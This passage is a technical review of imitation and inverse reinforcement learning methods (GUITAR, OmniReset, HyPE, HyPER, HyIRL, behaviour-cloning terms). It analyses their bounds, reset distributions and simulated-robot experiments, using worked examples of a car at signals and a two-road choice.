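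With resets to the demonstrator's states, PSDP (the policy search that works backwards from the last step) trains the second decision only at the hairpin, so the learner gets no practice at the fork. If it turns at random there, the valley road is worth 0.45, so PSDP selects the mountain road, which is worth 0.6, and the learner ends up 0.4 points behind the demonstrator. If practice also begins at the fork, the learner learns to turn left there, which makes the valley road worth 0.9 and leaves the learner only 0.1 points behind. More demonstrations would not have helped, because the demonstrator never goes through the valley.

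### The GUITAR loop

GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets) is Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' version of the imitation game with a free choice of starting states. It needs demonstrations, an environment that the engineer can reset to chosen states and, optionally, a second dataset of states. Each round has two steps:

1. The reward player compares the demonstrator's states and actions with those of the learner's latest policy, and shifts the reward towards one that separates them better. The update rule, online mirror descent, penalises large shifts, so the reward changes gradually.
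2. PSDP trains a new policy under this reward, beginning its rollouts at states from the reset distribution.

After n rounds, GUITAR returns the policy with the lowest validation error.

If the reset distribution contains only the demonstrator's states, GUITAR is essentially MMDP with the reward player moving first. The second dataset affects only where the learner's training episodes start, not the reward. Earlier methods that learned a reward from mediocre demonstrations had to assume something about their quality, such as a ranking. GUITAR needs no such assumption because it never treats the second dataset as behaviour to copy.

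### Reward-agnostic policy completeness

The lower bound from Jia and colleagues rules out efficient search in an arbitrary policy class Π, so some assumption about Π is unavoidable. GUITAR uses the one that Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proposed in an earlier workshop paper, *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*.

Its definition relies on the advantage A(s, a), which is how much more reward the learner collects if it takes action a once in state s and then follows its policy π, compared with following π from the start. For a policy π and a reward r, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define the policy completeness error as

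ε_Π(π, r) = E[ max over a of A(s, a) ] − max over π′ in Π of E[ A(s, π′(s)) ],

where the states s come from the demonstrations. The first term picks the best action separately in every state, while the second has to pick one policy from the class for all of them.

The reward-agnostic error, written simply ε_Π, is the largest value over every policy in Π and every reward in R.

### The bound and where its first term comes from

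With unlimited demonstrations and a reward class that contains the true reward, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that

J(π_E) − J(π̄) ≤ H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(ln|R|/n).

Here π̄ picks one of the n trained policies at random for each episode, and ε is the accuracy of PSDP's search. The demonstrator need not be in Π.

The first term comes from looking at a single round, in which PSDP has trained a policy π under a reward r:

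1. By the performance difference lemma, the demonstrator's lead under r is the sum over the H steps of the average advantage of its actions, at the states it visits.
2. Its action in a state cannot have a higher advantage than the best action there. Replacing the demonstrator's action with the best one can therefore only increase the sum.
3. By the definition above, the average advantage of the best actions at a step equals the best average that any policy in Π achieves, plus the completeness error at that step.
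4. PSDP has already chosen a nearly optimal policy from Π for each step, so the remaining improvement within Π is at most H·ε per step, or H²·ε in total. The completeness errors add up to at most H·ε_Π.

The no-regret argument from the analysis of NRMM then extends the result from the rewards chosen during training to the true reward, which adds the third term. The definition takes its maximum over single policies in Π, but PSDP returns a different policy for each step, so strictly the maximum has to include sequences of policies.

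If Π contains the demonstrator's policy, the second step is unnecessary, because PSDP has compared its choice with that policy directly, and the completeness error drops out of the argument. The first term arises because PSDP cannot make that comparison when the policy is outside Π.

The other two terms shrink slowly with more computation. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues point out that setting ε = 1/H makes the second term linear in the horizon. Over 100 steps, however, that term is still 100 points, the full score available in the task. Reducing it to 1 point requires ε = 0.0001 and therefore 10,000 times as many rollouts, since their number grows with 1/ε². With 1,000 candidate rewards, reducing the third term to 1 point takes about 69,000 rounds, each with its own policy search.

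### Is the error really linear?

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues conclude that GUITAR's misspecification error is linear in the horizon H, and that it therefore avoids the compounding errors of behaviour cloning. This holds only if ε_Π does not grow with H, and its definition allows any value from 0 to H. They state this requirement explicitly, and call the case where ε_Π stays below a constant "approximate policy completeness".

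Suppose the car can only drive, and 2% of the 100 junctions have "stop" signals. If each wrong action loses 1 point, ε_Π is 0.02 and the first term is 2. If each loses 100 points, ε_Π is 2 and the first term is 200, equal to the old εH² bound. A crash actually loses only the remaining points, so the exact first term is 57.5, which equals the car's true loss. At low error rates, however, this term still grows quadratically with the horizon.

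A car that can also wait does much better. A needless wait carries only a small penalty, so ε_Π is at most 0.098 however long the episode lasts, and doubling the number of junctions only doubles the first term, from 9.8 to 19.6. The demonstrator is outside the class whether or not the car can wait, but the error is linear in the number of junctions only when the class contains a way to avoid the mistake with the large penalty by accepting a small one. This improves on behaviour cloning, which would pick driving from the same class.

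These figures use the true reward alone, but ε_Π is a maximum over all of R. If R also contains the earlier reward that gives a point only for driving on "go", the car's best option is to drive and risk the crash, and the first term rises to 55.5.

| World | The car can | Rewards in R | ε_Π | First term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Drive or wait | Any that depend only on signal and action | At most 0.02 | At most 2 |
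| Crashes | Drive or wait | The true reward | 0.098 | 9.8 |
| Crashes | Drive or wait | The true reward and "drive on go" | 0.555 | 55.5 |
| Crashes | Only drive | The true reward | 0.575 | 57.5 |

In the world with tickets, the choice of R hardly matters because the car's actions do not affect later signals, so a wrong action can lose at most 1 point under any of these rewards. In the world with crashes, one action affects the rest of the episode, and ε_Π stays small only if R excludes every reward that makes the safe fallback look worthless.

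A large R is more likely to contain the true reward, which the theorem also requires, but also more likely to contain a reward that makes ε_Π large. When the reward player is a neural network, R is very large, and computing the maximum would require searching over all policies and all rewards. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues do not estimate ε_Π for any of their tasks, so it is unknown whether the favourable case applies.

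They also acknowledge that completeness does not measure recoverability. Suppose a better camera lets the car detect the officer, so that ε_Π is 0 under the true reward in both worlds, but imperfect training leaves it driving through one "stop" signal in 100. It then loses 0.02 points in the world with tickets and about 1 point in the world with crashes. The completeness error is the same in both because it measures the limits of the class, not the consequences of mistakes that remain after training. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues leave a combined measure to future work. They also leave open whether the demonstrator's ability to recover is the right thing to measure when the learner cannot recover in the same way.

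### Practising where the best realizable policy goes

ε_Π is measured at the demonstrator's states, and the example with two roads shows that even when it is small, the learner's best option may not be visible from those states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose covering the states visited by π*, the policy in Π with the smallest worst-case gap to the demonstrator. Because π* is in Π, the learner can reach these states and continue from them as π* does.

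The performance difference lemma supports this choice. With π* as the strong policy, the learner's errors count at the states that π* visits. If the practice rollouts for step h start from π*'s state distribution at that step, PSDP picks the policy in Π with the highest average advantage over that distribution. Because π* is also in Π, it cannot beat PSDP's choice by more than the search error, and the argument needs no completeness condition. The learner's loss to the demonstrator is then at most the worst-case gap of π*, plus the search and regret terms. In the example with two roads, π* takes the valley road, and the learner loses the same 0.1 points.

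In practice the proportions will be wrong, so the completeness error returns, multiplied by the coverage coefficient. Here the coefficient compares the states π* visits with those the reset distribution supplies. It is infinite if π* visits a state that the reset distribution never supplies.

Nobody knows π* before training, since the goal of training is to find it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues suggest approximating its states with data from a weaker policy that the learner can represent. This data could come from people operating the robot without a particular goal, or from mediocre attempts at the task by a robot of the same build. They suggest that many poor demonstrations from a robot of the same build may provide better starting states than good demonstrations from a body the learner cannot match.

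### The formal condition for extra data

To say when such data helps, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues consider N state-action pairs from the demonstrator and M from the weaker policy, and let practice begin at any of the N + M states with equal probability. With finite data, the first term of the bound becomes

H·ε_Π·min{ 1 + √(c/N), C_B·(1 + √(c/(N+M))) },

where c = ln(|Π||R|/δ), ε_Π is now an average over the mixed states, and C_B is the coverage coefficient of the extra data. The extra data helps when the second option is smaller, which means

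C_B < (1 + √(c/N)) / (1 + √(c/(N+M))).

This requirement is strict because C_B is never below 1. For a million policies, 1,000 rewards and δ = 0.05, c is about 23.7. With 50 pairs from the demonstrator and unlimited extra data, C_B must be below 1.69. With 100,000 pairs from each source, it must be below 1.0045, so the extra data would have to match the visiting frequencies of π* almost exactly.

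The condition also doesn't explain well why extra data should help a misspecified learner. It describes a reduction in sampling error, which disappears as demonstrations accumulate, but the problem with the valley road remains even with infinitely many demonstrations. Both options in the minimum use the completeness error on the mixed states, so they are two bounds on the same procedure, and neither describes practice from the demonstrator's states alone.

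For the first option, the proof also mistakenly adds the averages over the two datasets without weighting them by size. Correct weighting multiplies that option's bound by (N+M)/N, which is 2 for datasets of equal size. The threshold for C_B rises by the same factor, so the extra data passes the test more easily, but only because the alternative bound is worse.

The theorem measures C_B against the demonstrator's states, but the condition above uses those of π* instead. This adds a term that depends on the distance between the two sets of states. The term is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect which is smaller, but it can make the bound useless if the two policies visit different states. The direct argument from the performance difference lemma is a better reason to cover π*'s states.

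### Experiments with the right states supplied

All the experiments use simulated robots. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues trained most of the demonstrator policies themselves, and one set of runs uses a public dataset. They compare GUITAR with FILTER, which resets to the demonstrator's states, and with MM, which plays the same game from the real start. These three methods share their demonstrations, training settings and underlying algorithm, so only the starting states differ. All three replace PSDP with standard reinforcement learning algorithms for neural networks. The comparison also includes two versions of behaviour cloning, one trained on the demonstrator's data and one on that data plus the extra dataset.

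| Task | What differs for the learner | GUITAR's starting states | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked maze | A block closes the demonstrator's route | From π* | 10 | The only interactive method to solve the maze |
| Time-limited maze | Episodes end after 50 steps | The part of the route within reach | 5 | Faster learning than FILTER |
| Changed bodies (Ant, Humanoid) | Joint ranges and body part sizes | From π* | 5 | Faster learning than MM; FILTER cannot run |

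In the blocked maze, a four-legged robot has to get from the left side to the right. The demonstrator takes the top corridor and earns 1. In the learner's maze, the entrance to that corridor is blocked, but a bottom corridor is open, where the learner can earn at most 0.9. FILTER trains from positions beyond the block, close to the goal, so it learns the end of a route that the learner cannot enter. MM has to find the bottom corridor by exploration. Neither method solved the maze in the training runs that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues plot, which cover about 1.25 million environment steps.

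In this task, the reward player is given only the robot's left-to-right position. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues restricted it this way for all three interactive methods because the two routes differ in top-to-bottom position. Without this restriction, a reward for being in the top corridor would separate the demonstrator from any policy the learner could use. The restriction is sensible, but it requires the designer to know in advance that this difference is harmless.

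A more serious limitation is the source of the extra data. For the blocked maze and the changed bodies, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues trained a separate policy in the learner's own environment, treated it as π*, and recorded 100,000 state-action pairs from it. An engineer who had this policy would not need imitation learning. The runs show that starting states from π* help when they are available, which is a fair test of the theory but not of the method as an engineer would use it. Behaviour cloning on π*'s data alone would have been an informative baseline, since that data comes from a policy that solves the learner's maze. The two cloning baselines instead use the demonstrator's data alone or a mixture of both, and the demonstrator's half follows a route that is blocked for the learner.

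The time-limited maze is closer to ordinary practice. The demonstrator and the learner are in the same maze, but the learner's episodes end before it can reach the second half. GUITAR's starting states come from the demonstrator's policy, with each recording cut off at the limit. An engineer who knows how far the learner can get could do the same by deleting the later part of each demonstration, without knowing π*. GUITAR's advantage over FILTER was smaller here than in the blocked maze.

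In the experiments with changed bodies, the learner's humanoid has a right thigh 50% larger than the demonstrator's and a left knee that bends through a different range. The ant's leg segments are 38% larger. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues could not run FILTER because the learner's body cannot be placed in the demonstrator's recorded poses. The experiments therefore show that resets to π*'s states are better than no resets, but they don't compare them with resets to the demonstrator's states. Approximate resets to the demonstrator's states might have been possible, as they were for Zou and colleagues' humanoid.

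These tasks also differ from the theorem's setting. The performance difference lemma compares two policies in the same environment, with the demonstrator outside Π, but in these tasks the demonstrator and the learner act in different environments. In the blocked maze, the demonstrator's route runs through a position that is now inside a wall, so no policy could follow it, even one outside Π. The experiments therefore support the intuition behind the theorem but don't test the bound.

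### Experiments with imperfect data and partial coverage

GUITAR is intended for use with data from a mediocre policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues report testing this in an appendix on three MuJoCo simulator tasks (Ant, Hopper and Humanoid), with five runs per task. The demonstrations for each task covered less than one full episode, with 50 state-action pairs for Ant, 100 for Humanoid and 600 for Hopper. The extra data came from the demonstrator's policy, with random actions replacing 25% of its actions for Ant and 5% for the other two tasks.

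They also assumed that the robot could not be placed in an arbitrary state. Instead of a reset, a behaviour-cloned policy acted for a random number of steps before the learner took over. FILTER trained this policy on the demonstrations, and GUITAR trained it on both the demonstrations and the noisy data.

GUITAR did better where cloning the combined data gave a better policy. On Humanoid, the cloned policy was poor and the modified starts brought no visible benefit.

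In these appendix runs, however, the learner has the same body and environment as the demonstrator, so there is no mismatch. The extra data is a noisy copy of the demonstrator's behaviour, so it widens coverage of states the learner was already trying to reach. The main experiments use a mismatched learner but give it ideal data. The case that motivates the method, a mismatched learner with only mediocre data of its own, remains untested.

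In another appendix, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested whether the reset distribution has to cover all of π*'s states. They used a public dataset for two large maze tasks and treated the policy that produced it as realizable. They split the recordings into episodes shorter than 500 steps and longer ones. Over 10 runs, resets to states from the short episodes worked about as well as resets to states from the full dataset, while resets to states from the long episodes failed to solve the task.

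So full coverage was not necessary, and states from a good policy were not always enough. The states in the short episodes lie closer to the goals, which may explain the difference, because a learner that starts near a goal finds reward quickly, as in the combination lock. A coverage coefficient does not capture this effect, since it compares how often states are visited and gives no extra weight to those where learning is hard or reward is near. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues leave a theory of the best subset of states to future work.

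### Building broad resets by hand

A designer with a simulator can also construct starting states without recording any policy. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* does this for robot manipulation with a method called OmniReset, and compares it with methods that start from demonstrations.

OmniReset generates four kinds of state for a task such as screwing a leg into a table. In the first two, the object lies somewhere on the table, with the gripper either elsewhere or close to one of 1,000 computed grasp points. In the third, the gripper holds the object in the air, and in the fourth, the object is at the goal or slightly dislodged from it. A physics check removes impossible states, and each training episode begins at a random state from those that remain. The states have no order, and the learner gets no guidance on how to move from one kind to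 another.

Each of the three baselines had 100 successful demonstrations. One always started from the ordinary beginning of the task and added a behaviour-cloning term to its objective. The other two reset the robot to states from the demonstrations, as FILTER does. One of these also rewarded the robot for following the recorded motion, and the other chose starting states based on the learner's success so far.

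The baselines made some progress on the easy versions of the tasks, where the object always began in nearly the same place. On the hard versions, where the object could begin anywhere in an area about 300 times as large, the baselines struggled while OmniReset reached high success rates. On the table leg task, the baselines had moderate success from states near the goal but made little progress from the ordinary start.

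This fits the argument for covering more than the demonstrator's states, but OmniReset had far more starting states, so breadth and quantity varied together. It also needed 8 to 24 hours of computation on four data-centre GPUs per task. With fewer parallel simulations, the robot still learned to finish from near the goal but had trouble with the full task.

Broad coverage is also risky in theory, since one irrelevant starting state was enough to mislead PSDP in the ledge example. This doesn't seem to have happened here. For example, the robot learned to insert a drawer by flipping it over and pushing it in, and did not use the states in which it already held the drawer. A large network given the position of every object can probably learn separate actions for relevant and irrelevant states, which is roughly what completeness requires.

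OmniReset differs from GUITAR mainly in its reward, which is hand-written. It gives 1 point for success and smaller amounts for bringing the gripper to the object and the object to the goal, with penalties for jerky or unsafe motion. The weights are the same for every task, so the reward took only modest effort to write, but it always defined success for the learner. OmniReset is therefore evidence about which states reinforcement learning should start from. Imitation learning would have to score behaviour across this broad range of states using a reward learned from demonstrations that never visit most of them.

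Success rates drop when policies must work from camera images, a separate loss that better starting states for the first policy do not remove. The policies that observed exact object positions succeeded in 95% of simulated attempts at peg insertion and 94% at the table leg. Policies trained to imitate them from camera images, using 80,000 recorded episodes, succeeded in 55% and 44%.

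## Mixing demonstration data into inverse reinforcement learning: HyPE and behaviour-cloning terms

FILTER and GUITAR need an environment that can place the learner in a chosen state. This isn't possible with a real robot halfway through a backflip, for example. Other methods start every episode at the task's usual start and use the demonstrations as extra training data for the learner.

### Keeping up with the demonstrator on average

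Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) solves a harder problem than imitation requires. An imitator only has to do as well as the demonstrator, but in every round IRL searches for the best policy under the current reward, even when the demonstrator is far from the best.

They call a search procedure an expert-relative regret oracle if it limits the learner's total shortfall behind the demonstrator over any sequence of rewards. For the average of the policies found in this way, they prove that

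J(π_E) − J(π̄) ≤ (average shortfall under the chosen rewards) + H·(average regret of the reward player).

The regret is how much better the reward player could have separated the two policies with one fixed reward chosen in hindsight. The proof is essentially the no-regret argument that Swamy and colleagues used for MMDP and NRMM, but they required the learner to perform nearly as well as the demonstrator in every round. Requiring this only on average across rounds allows more search procedures, including some that need no resets.

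The proof requires the true reward to be in R, but it doesn't require the demonstrator's policy to be in Π. Whether that policy is in Π does matter for the first term. In the world with crashes, every policy that ignores the officer scores at least 9.6 points below the demonstrator under the true reward, so no search procedure can make that shortfall small.

### HyPE: value estimates from both sources

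Ren and colleagues' first algorithm, HyPE (Hybrid Policy Emulation), trains a function Q(s, a) that predicts the remaining reward after action a in state s. Each round has four steps:

1. The reward player adjusts the reward to raise the demonstrator's score relative to the learner's.
2. The learner runs its policy from the ordinary start and mixes the new episodes with recorded ones.
3. It labels all of this data with the current reward and fits Q, so that each prediction matches the reward just received plus the prediction for the next state.
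4. It changes its policy to prefer actions with a higher Q.

In a tree with reward at a single leaf, a learner without demonstrations has to find that leaf by chance. HyPE learns where the reward is from the demonstrator's recorded path, and fitting Q passes this information back towards the root. HyPE also needs the learner's own episodes to correct values that are too high on branches the demonstrator never took.

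The guarantee applies when HyPE uses an existing algorithm, HyQ, for the third and fourth steps. With M iterations of HyQ in each round, the loss is at most of order H²/√M, plus H times the reward player's average regret. This bound requires a demonstrator in Π, a true reward in R, Bellman completeness and a low bilinear rank. Bellman completeness means that applying one exact update to any Q function in the class gives another function in the class. A low bilinear rank limits how complicated the environment can be for exploration.

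Ren and colleagues conclude that about H² iterations are enough to avoid compounding errors. But after M = H² iterations, the first term is still H, or 100 points over 100 steps. If the unstated constant is 1, reducing that term to 1 point takes 100 million iterations.

### HyPER: resets inside a learned model

The second algorithm, HyPER, learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It fits the model to demonstrations and learner data, then improves the policy inside the model, starting from states in the demonstrations. Resetting a learned model only means giving it a different input, so HyPER gets the benefit of expert resets without resetting the real environment. Several tasks in the same surroundings, such as a kitchen, could share one model.

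Its loss is at most (ε̄_π + 2√ε̄_M)·H², plus the same regret term. Here ε̄_π is the average error of the policy search, and ε̄_M is the average KL divergence (the expected logarithm of the ratio of real to predicted probabilities) between the real and predicted next states. The proof also assumes that the class of models contains the real environment. Keeping the model's contribution below 1 point over 100 steps requires ε̄_M to be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is far more accuracy than one could expect from a learned model of a robot.

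The policy search competes with the demonstrator only because the demonstrator's policy is one of its candidates. If that policy were outside the class, the bound would presumably include a completeness error like the one in GUITAR's bound, but measured inside the learned model. Ren and colleagues don't derive such a bound. They leave the case of an unrealizable demonstrator to future work and conjecture that their approach is robust to it, as older interactive methods are.

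### Locomotion and mazes

The experiments used four simulated locomotion tasks (Ant, Humanoid, Hopper and Walker) and two versions of a large AntMaze. For each locomotion task, 64 demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning. As in the FILTER experiments, random actions sometimes replaced the learner's actions, which does not put the demonstrator's policy outside the model class.

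Ren and colleagues compared HyPE and HyPER with behaviour cloning, FILTER, the imitation game without resets, the same game with a cloning term, and IQ-Learn, which replaces the separate reward with differences between Q values. The model-free methods ran for 1 million environment steps, and HyPER ran for 150,000. HyPE and HyPER approached the demonstrator's performance in fewer steps than the other methods, and their advantage was larger on the harder tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest that the two algorithms outperformed FILTER because they use the demonstrator's actions as well as its states, while FILTER uses only the states. With only five demonstrations, HyPE was still the fastest of the model-free IRL methods, but HyPER did poorly, probably because it had too little data to learn an accurate model.

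In AntMaze, FILTER and the imitation game without resets both scored zero. HyPE did better, but it passed behaviour cloning only when combined with resets in the real maze. HyPER also passed behaviour cloning, with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets needed.

FILTER scored zero despite its earlier success in AntMaze. Ren and colleagues explain that Swamy and colleagues' strongest AntMaze results also came from training on demonstration data, which the FILTER paper did not mention explicitly. Resets therefore contributed less to those results than they first appeared to.

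The new AntMaze runs don't isolate the effect of hybrid training either. The policy optimiser, TD3+BC, already contains a cloning term, and the three model-free methods started with 10,000 steps of behaviour cloning.

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer and the value target

Many reinforcement learning algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) draws half of each training batch from demonstrations instead. The practical version of HyPE makes nearly the same change, also training Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on samples from both the replay buffer and the demonstrations.

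Their other change affects the value target, the number that Q learns to predict. Normally the target is the reward plus the value of the learner's own next action. If the policy lags behind Q, that action may be poor and the target too low. At recorded states, Wu and Choudhury therefore use

α·ln( exp(Q(s′, a_E)/α) + exp(Q(s′, a)/α) )

as the value of the next state s′, where a_E is the demonstrator's next action, a is the learner's and α controls the smoothing. This is a soft maximum. With α = 1 and values of 10 and 6 for the two actions, it gives 10.02, while the learner's action alone would give 6.

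They counted the training iterations needed to reach 70% of the demonstrator's score, starting from a standard IRL method and averaging over five runs:

| Task | Standard method | Demonstrations in the buffer | Buffer and value target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

Each iteration took 5,000 environment steps to train the policy and 10,000 more to update the reward. The buffer alone hardly helped on HalfCheetah. Batches of only demonstrations did worse than mixed ones, presumably because nothing then lowers the values of states outside the demonstrations.

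Wu and Choudhury argue that demonstrations in the buffer can help even a learner that cannot copy the demonstrator everywhere, because it can use the parts it can follow. Their closest test is a tree in which the learner has "shaky hands" and takes a random action 20% of the time. The demonstrator does not, so the recordings never show a recovery. The learner with demonstrations in its buffer returned to the recorded path, while behaviour cloning did not. But in this test the learner could represent the demonstrator's policy, and every state had an action that led back up the tree.

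The replay method can go wrong when the demonstrator has information that the learner lacks. In the earlier two-road example, the learner gets round the mountain hairpin on 60% of attempts and can earn 0.9 by the valley road. Suppose it has already learned to turn left at the valley fork and trains under the true reward. The demonstrator always gets round the hairpin because it feels the tyres slip. The learner cannot tell the demonstrator's attempts from its own, so Q averages over both. If half the data comes from the demonstrator and the learner always takes the mountain road, that road's Q-value is 0.8, and the learner correctly prefers the valley.

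But as it takes the mountain road less often, it adds fewer of its own failures to the data, and the estimate rises towards 1. The two roads look equally good when it takes the mountain road a third of the time. It then earns 0.8 on average, whereas always taking the valley road would earn 0.9.

A different body can cause the same error, because a recorded transition shows what the action did for the demonstrator's body. If the learner has the same senses and body as the demonstrator but a smaller network, the recorded transitions are correct for the learner too. The modified value target can still be too high, because it assumes that the demonstrator's next action is available to the learner, even if no policy in the class would choose it in that state.

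### Pessimism about states outside the data

Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that adding demonstrations to the buffer does not prevent needless exploration, because the learner may still try every branch to find out that it is worthless. Their method, HyIRL, searches for a policy with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Such algorithms learn from a fixed dataset and usually assign low values to actions the data does not cover.

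In one formulation, training pushes the policy toward actions with higher values than the recorded ones. It pushes the value function to assign lower values to the policy's actions, but penalizes predictions that contradict the recorded rewards and transitions. In the tree, a branch that the demonstrator never took gets a very low value, so the learner stays on the recorded path. HyIRL still runs each new policy in the environment. It uses those episodes to update the reward and adds them to the buffer, where they can help the learner learn to recover from mistakes.

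Wu and colleagues tried four offline algorithms on four locomotion tasks, with about 64 demonstrations per task and three or four runs each. They counted the iterations until the learner held 90% of the demonstrator's score for five iterations in a row. HyIRL took fewer iterations on average than Soft Actor-Critic with demonstrations in its buffer in 14 of the 16 combinations of algorithm and task, and both exceptions were on HalfCheetah. On Walker2d, HyIRL's averages ranged from 6 to 107 iterations, compared with 597 for Soft Actor-Critic.

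In a small AntMaze, HyIRL reached 97% of the demonstrator's score, behaviour cloning reached 74%, and Soft Actor-Critic with demonstrations in its buffer reached 21%. On HalfCheetah with random actions 1% of the time, the best scores were 107% for HyIRL, 78% for behaviour cloning and 100% for Soft Actor-Critic. HyIRL's pessimistic learner could therefore recover from small disturbances, although the simpler Soft Actor-Critic method did nearly as well on HalfCheetah.

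Wu and colleagues assume that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. They say it is unclear whether pessimism is appropriate if this assumption fails, because the learner may then need a different path to the same goal. In the two-road example, the valley road does not appear in the recordings, so a pessimistic learner gives it a low value and keeps earning 0.6 on the mountain road. Recordings of the valley road from another source could correct this, as GUITAR's extra starting states do.

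### A cloning loss or a cloned starting policy

The most direct way of mixing the two methods is to add the behaviour-cloning loss to the learner's objective. Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, combine it with GAIL, which rewards the learner for behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from the demonstrator's. The loss in iteration t is

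α_t·(cloning loss) + (1 − α_t)·(GAIL's policy loss).

The weight α_t starts near 1 and halves every 10 iterations. Early in training the classifier's rewards are not very informative, so the learner mostly copies recorded actions. Later it relies on the learned reward.

Jena and colleagues also tried a cloned starting policy, which they trained further with GAIL alone. These are four of their results, averaged over three runs for the locomotion tasks:

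| Task | Cloning | GAIL | Cloned start, then GAIL | Decaying cloning term | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,967 | 2,733 | 1,238 | 3,942 | 4,067 |
| Hopper | 1,776 | 3,036 | 14 | 3,554 | 3,593 |
| Walker2d | 789 | 6,718 | 712 | 6,800 | 6,513 |
| Car Racing | 695 | 420 | 595 | 733 | 740 |

Starting GAIL from a cloned policy did worse than training GAIL from scratch on all three locomotion tasks in the table. Jena and colleagues suggest that a network first trained on part of the data may generalise poorly, and that in Car Racing GAIL's noisy early rewards damaged the cloned policy. GAIL with a decaying behaviour-cloning term did best on all four tasks, and in Car Racing it needed at most a tenth as much interaction as GAIL alone.

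They compared fixed and decaying weights using a single recorded episode per task. Higher fixed weights sped up learning but lowered final scores, which they attribute to overfitting. The decaying weight gave both fast learning and the best final score. The experiment therefore concerns finite-sample error, which more demonstrations would reduce, and provides no direct evidence about misspecification.

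Ren and colleagues' baseline with a cloning term gave that term a fixed weight. They tried six weights from 0.5 to 10 and picked the best for each task, which was 0.5 for Humanoid and Walker and 1 for Ant and Hopper. Since 0.5 was the lowest weight they tried, a lower one might have worked better for Humanoid and Walker. They also warn that staying close to a cloned policy can average different ways of doing a task. For example, if some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the averaged policy steers into it.

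| Method | What changes | Guarantee on the loss | Interaction reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPE | Q and the policy also train on demonstrations | Order H²/√M plus regret, with the demonstrator in Π | 1 million steps |
| HyPER | Search inside a learned model | (ε̄_π + 2√ε̄_M)·H² plus regret, with the demonstrator in Π | 150,000 steps |
| Expert bootstrapping | Demonstrations in the buffer and value target | None | 0.1 to 1.7 million steps to 70% of the demonstrator's score |
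| HyIRL | Low values outside the data | None | 6 to 180 iterations to 90% |
| Decaying cloning term | Cloning loss in the policy's objective | None | At least 10 times less than GAIL in Car Racing |

All five methods need an environment in which to run ordinary episodes, but none needs to reset it to recorded states. The demonstrators in the locomotion experiments were trained policies. Jena and colleagues also used a path-planning algorithm as the demonstrator in a grid world.

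### Fixed and decaying weights outside the class

The car that cannot detect the officer shows what a fixed cloning weight does under misspecification. Suppose crashes end the episode, the reward player has found the true reward, and the car drives with the same probability at every junction. It minimises α times its log loss plus 1 − α times the points it loses, both summed over 100 junctions. The best driving probability for each weight is:

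| Cloning weight α | Probability of driving | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 57.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 56.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 44.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 21.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 9.8 |

With equal weights, the car behaves almost like a pure clone. The demonstrator drives at 98% of junctions, and the cloning term pushes the car to do the same without the signal that makes it safe. With any fixed positive weight on the cloning term, the car cannot learn to wait at every junction, because a policy that never drives has infinite log loss. More demonstrations would not change this. The term does little harm in the world with tickets, where a pure clone loses 2.2 points and the best policy loses 2.

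Decaying the cloning term's weight solves the problem for this car. On Jena and colleagues' schedule, the weight falls to 0.1 after about 33 iterations and to 0.01 after about 66. Every reduction in the probability of driving reduces the expected loss, so the car can move from the cloned policy to waiting everywhere by small improvements. But if the reward class R includes the reward that gives points only for driving on "go", the imitation game itself favours driving, and removing the cloning term does not help.

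Decaying the cloning weight is not enough in the two-road example. The demonstrations contain only the mountain road, so the cloning term pushes the probability of taking the valley road towards zero. By the time the weight is small, the learner has rarely reached the valley fork. If it still turns at random there, the valley road is worth 0.45 and the mountain road 0.6, so the learned reward still favours the mountain road. A fixed weight can be worse, because if we count only the choice of road, any weight above about 0.23 makes the mountain road the best choice even for a learner that already turns left at the fork.

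A decaying weight on the behaviour-cloning term works if small changes to the cloned policy lead to steady improvement. It can fail if better behaviour depends on a skill that the learner never practises while copying the demonstrator.

### When the two losses have the same solution

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a setting where the cloning and IRL losses don't conflict. Its IRL method adds a bonus for randomness and finds the best policy for each candidate reward. With unlimited data, choosing a reward by the imitation game gives the same result as choosing the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable. This holds even if no reward in the class explains the demonstrator. Adding a cloning term would therefore not change the solution.

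The car differs because its policy class is limited separately from the rewards. In the theorem, the learner can respond to a reward with any policy, including one that reads the officer's signal. The car cannot read that signal, so it needs a compromise policy found in neither the demonstrations nor an unrestricted best response.

By the converse of the same theorem, behaviour cloning over any policy class with bounded log-probabilities is equivalent to this kind of IRL with the policies' own log-probabilities as the candidate rewards. With those rewards, IRL would also have the car drive at 98% of junctions and lose 57 points. Whether an IRL method avoids serious mistakes therefore depends on its candidate rewards.

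The paper's statistical guarantees cover misspecification, but they are stated in terms of KL divergence from the demonstrator's episodes, relative to the smallest divergence that any policy in the class achieves. A policy can satisfy them and still lose most of the available reward.

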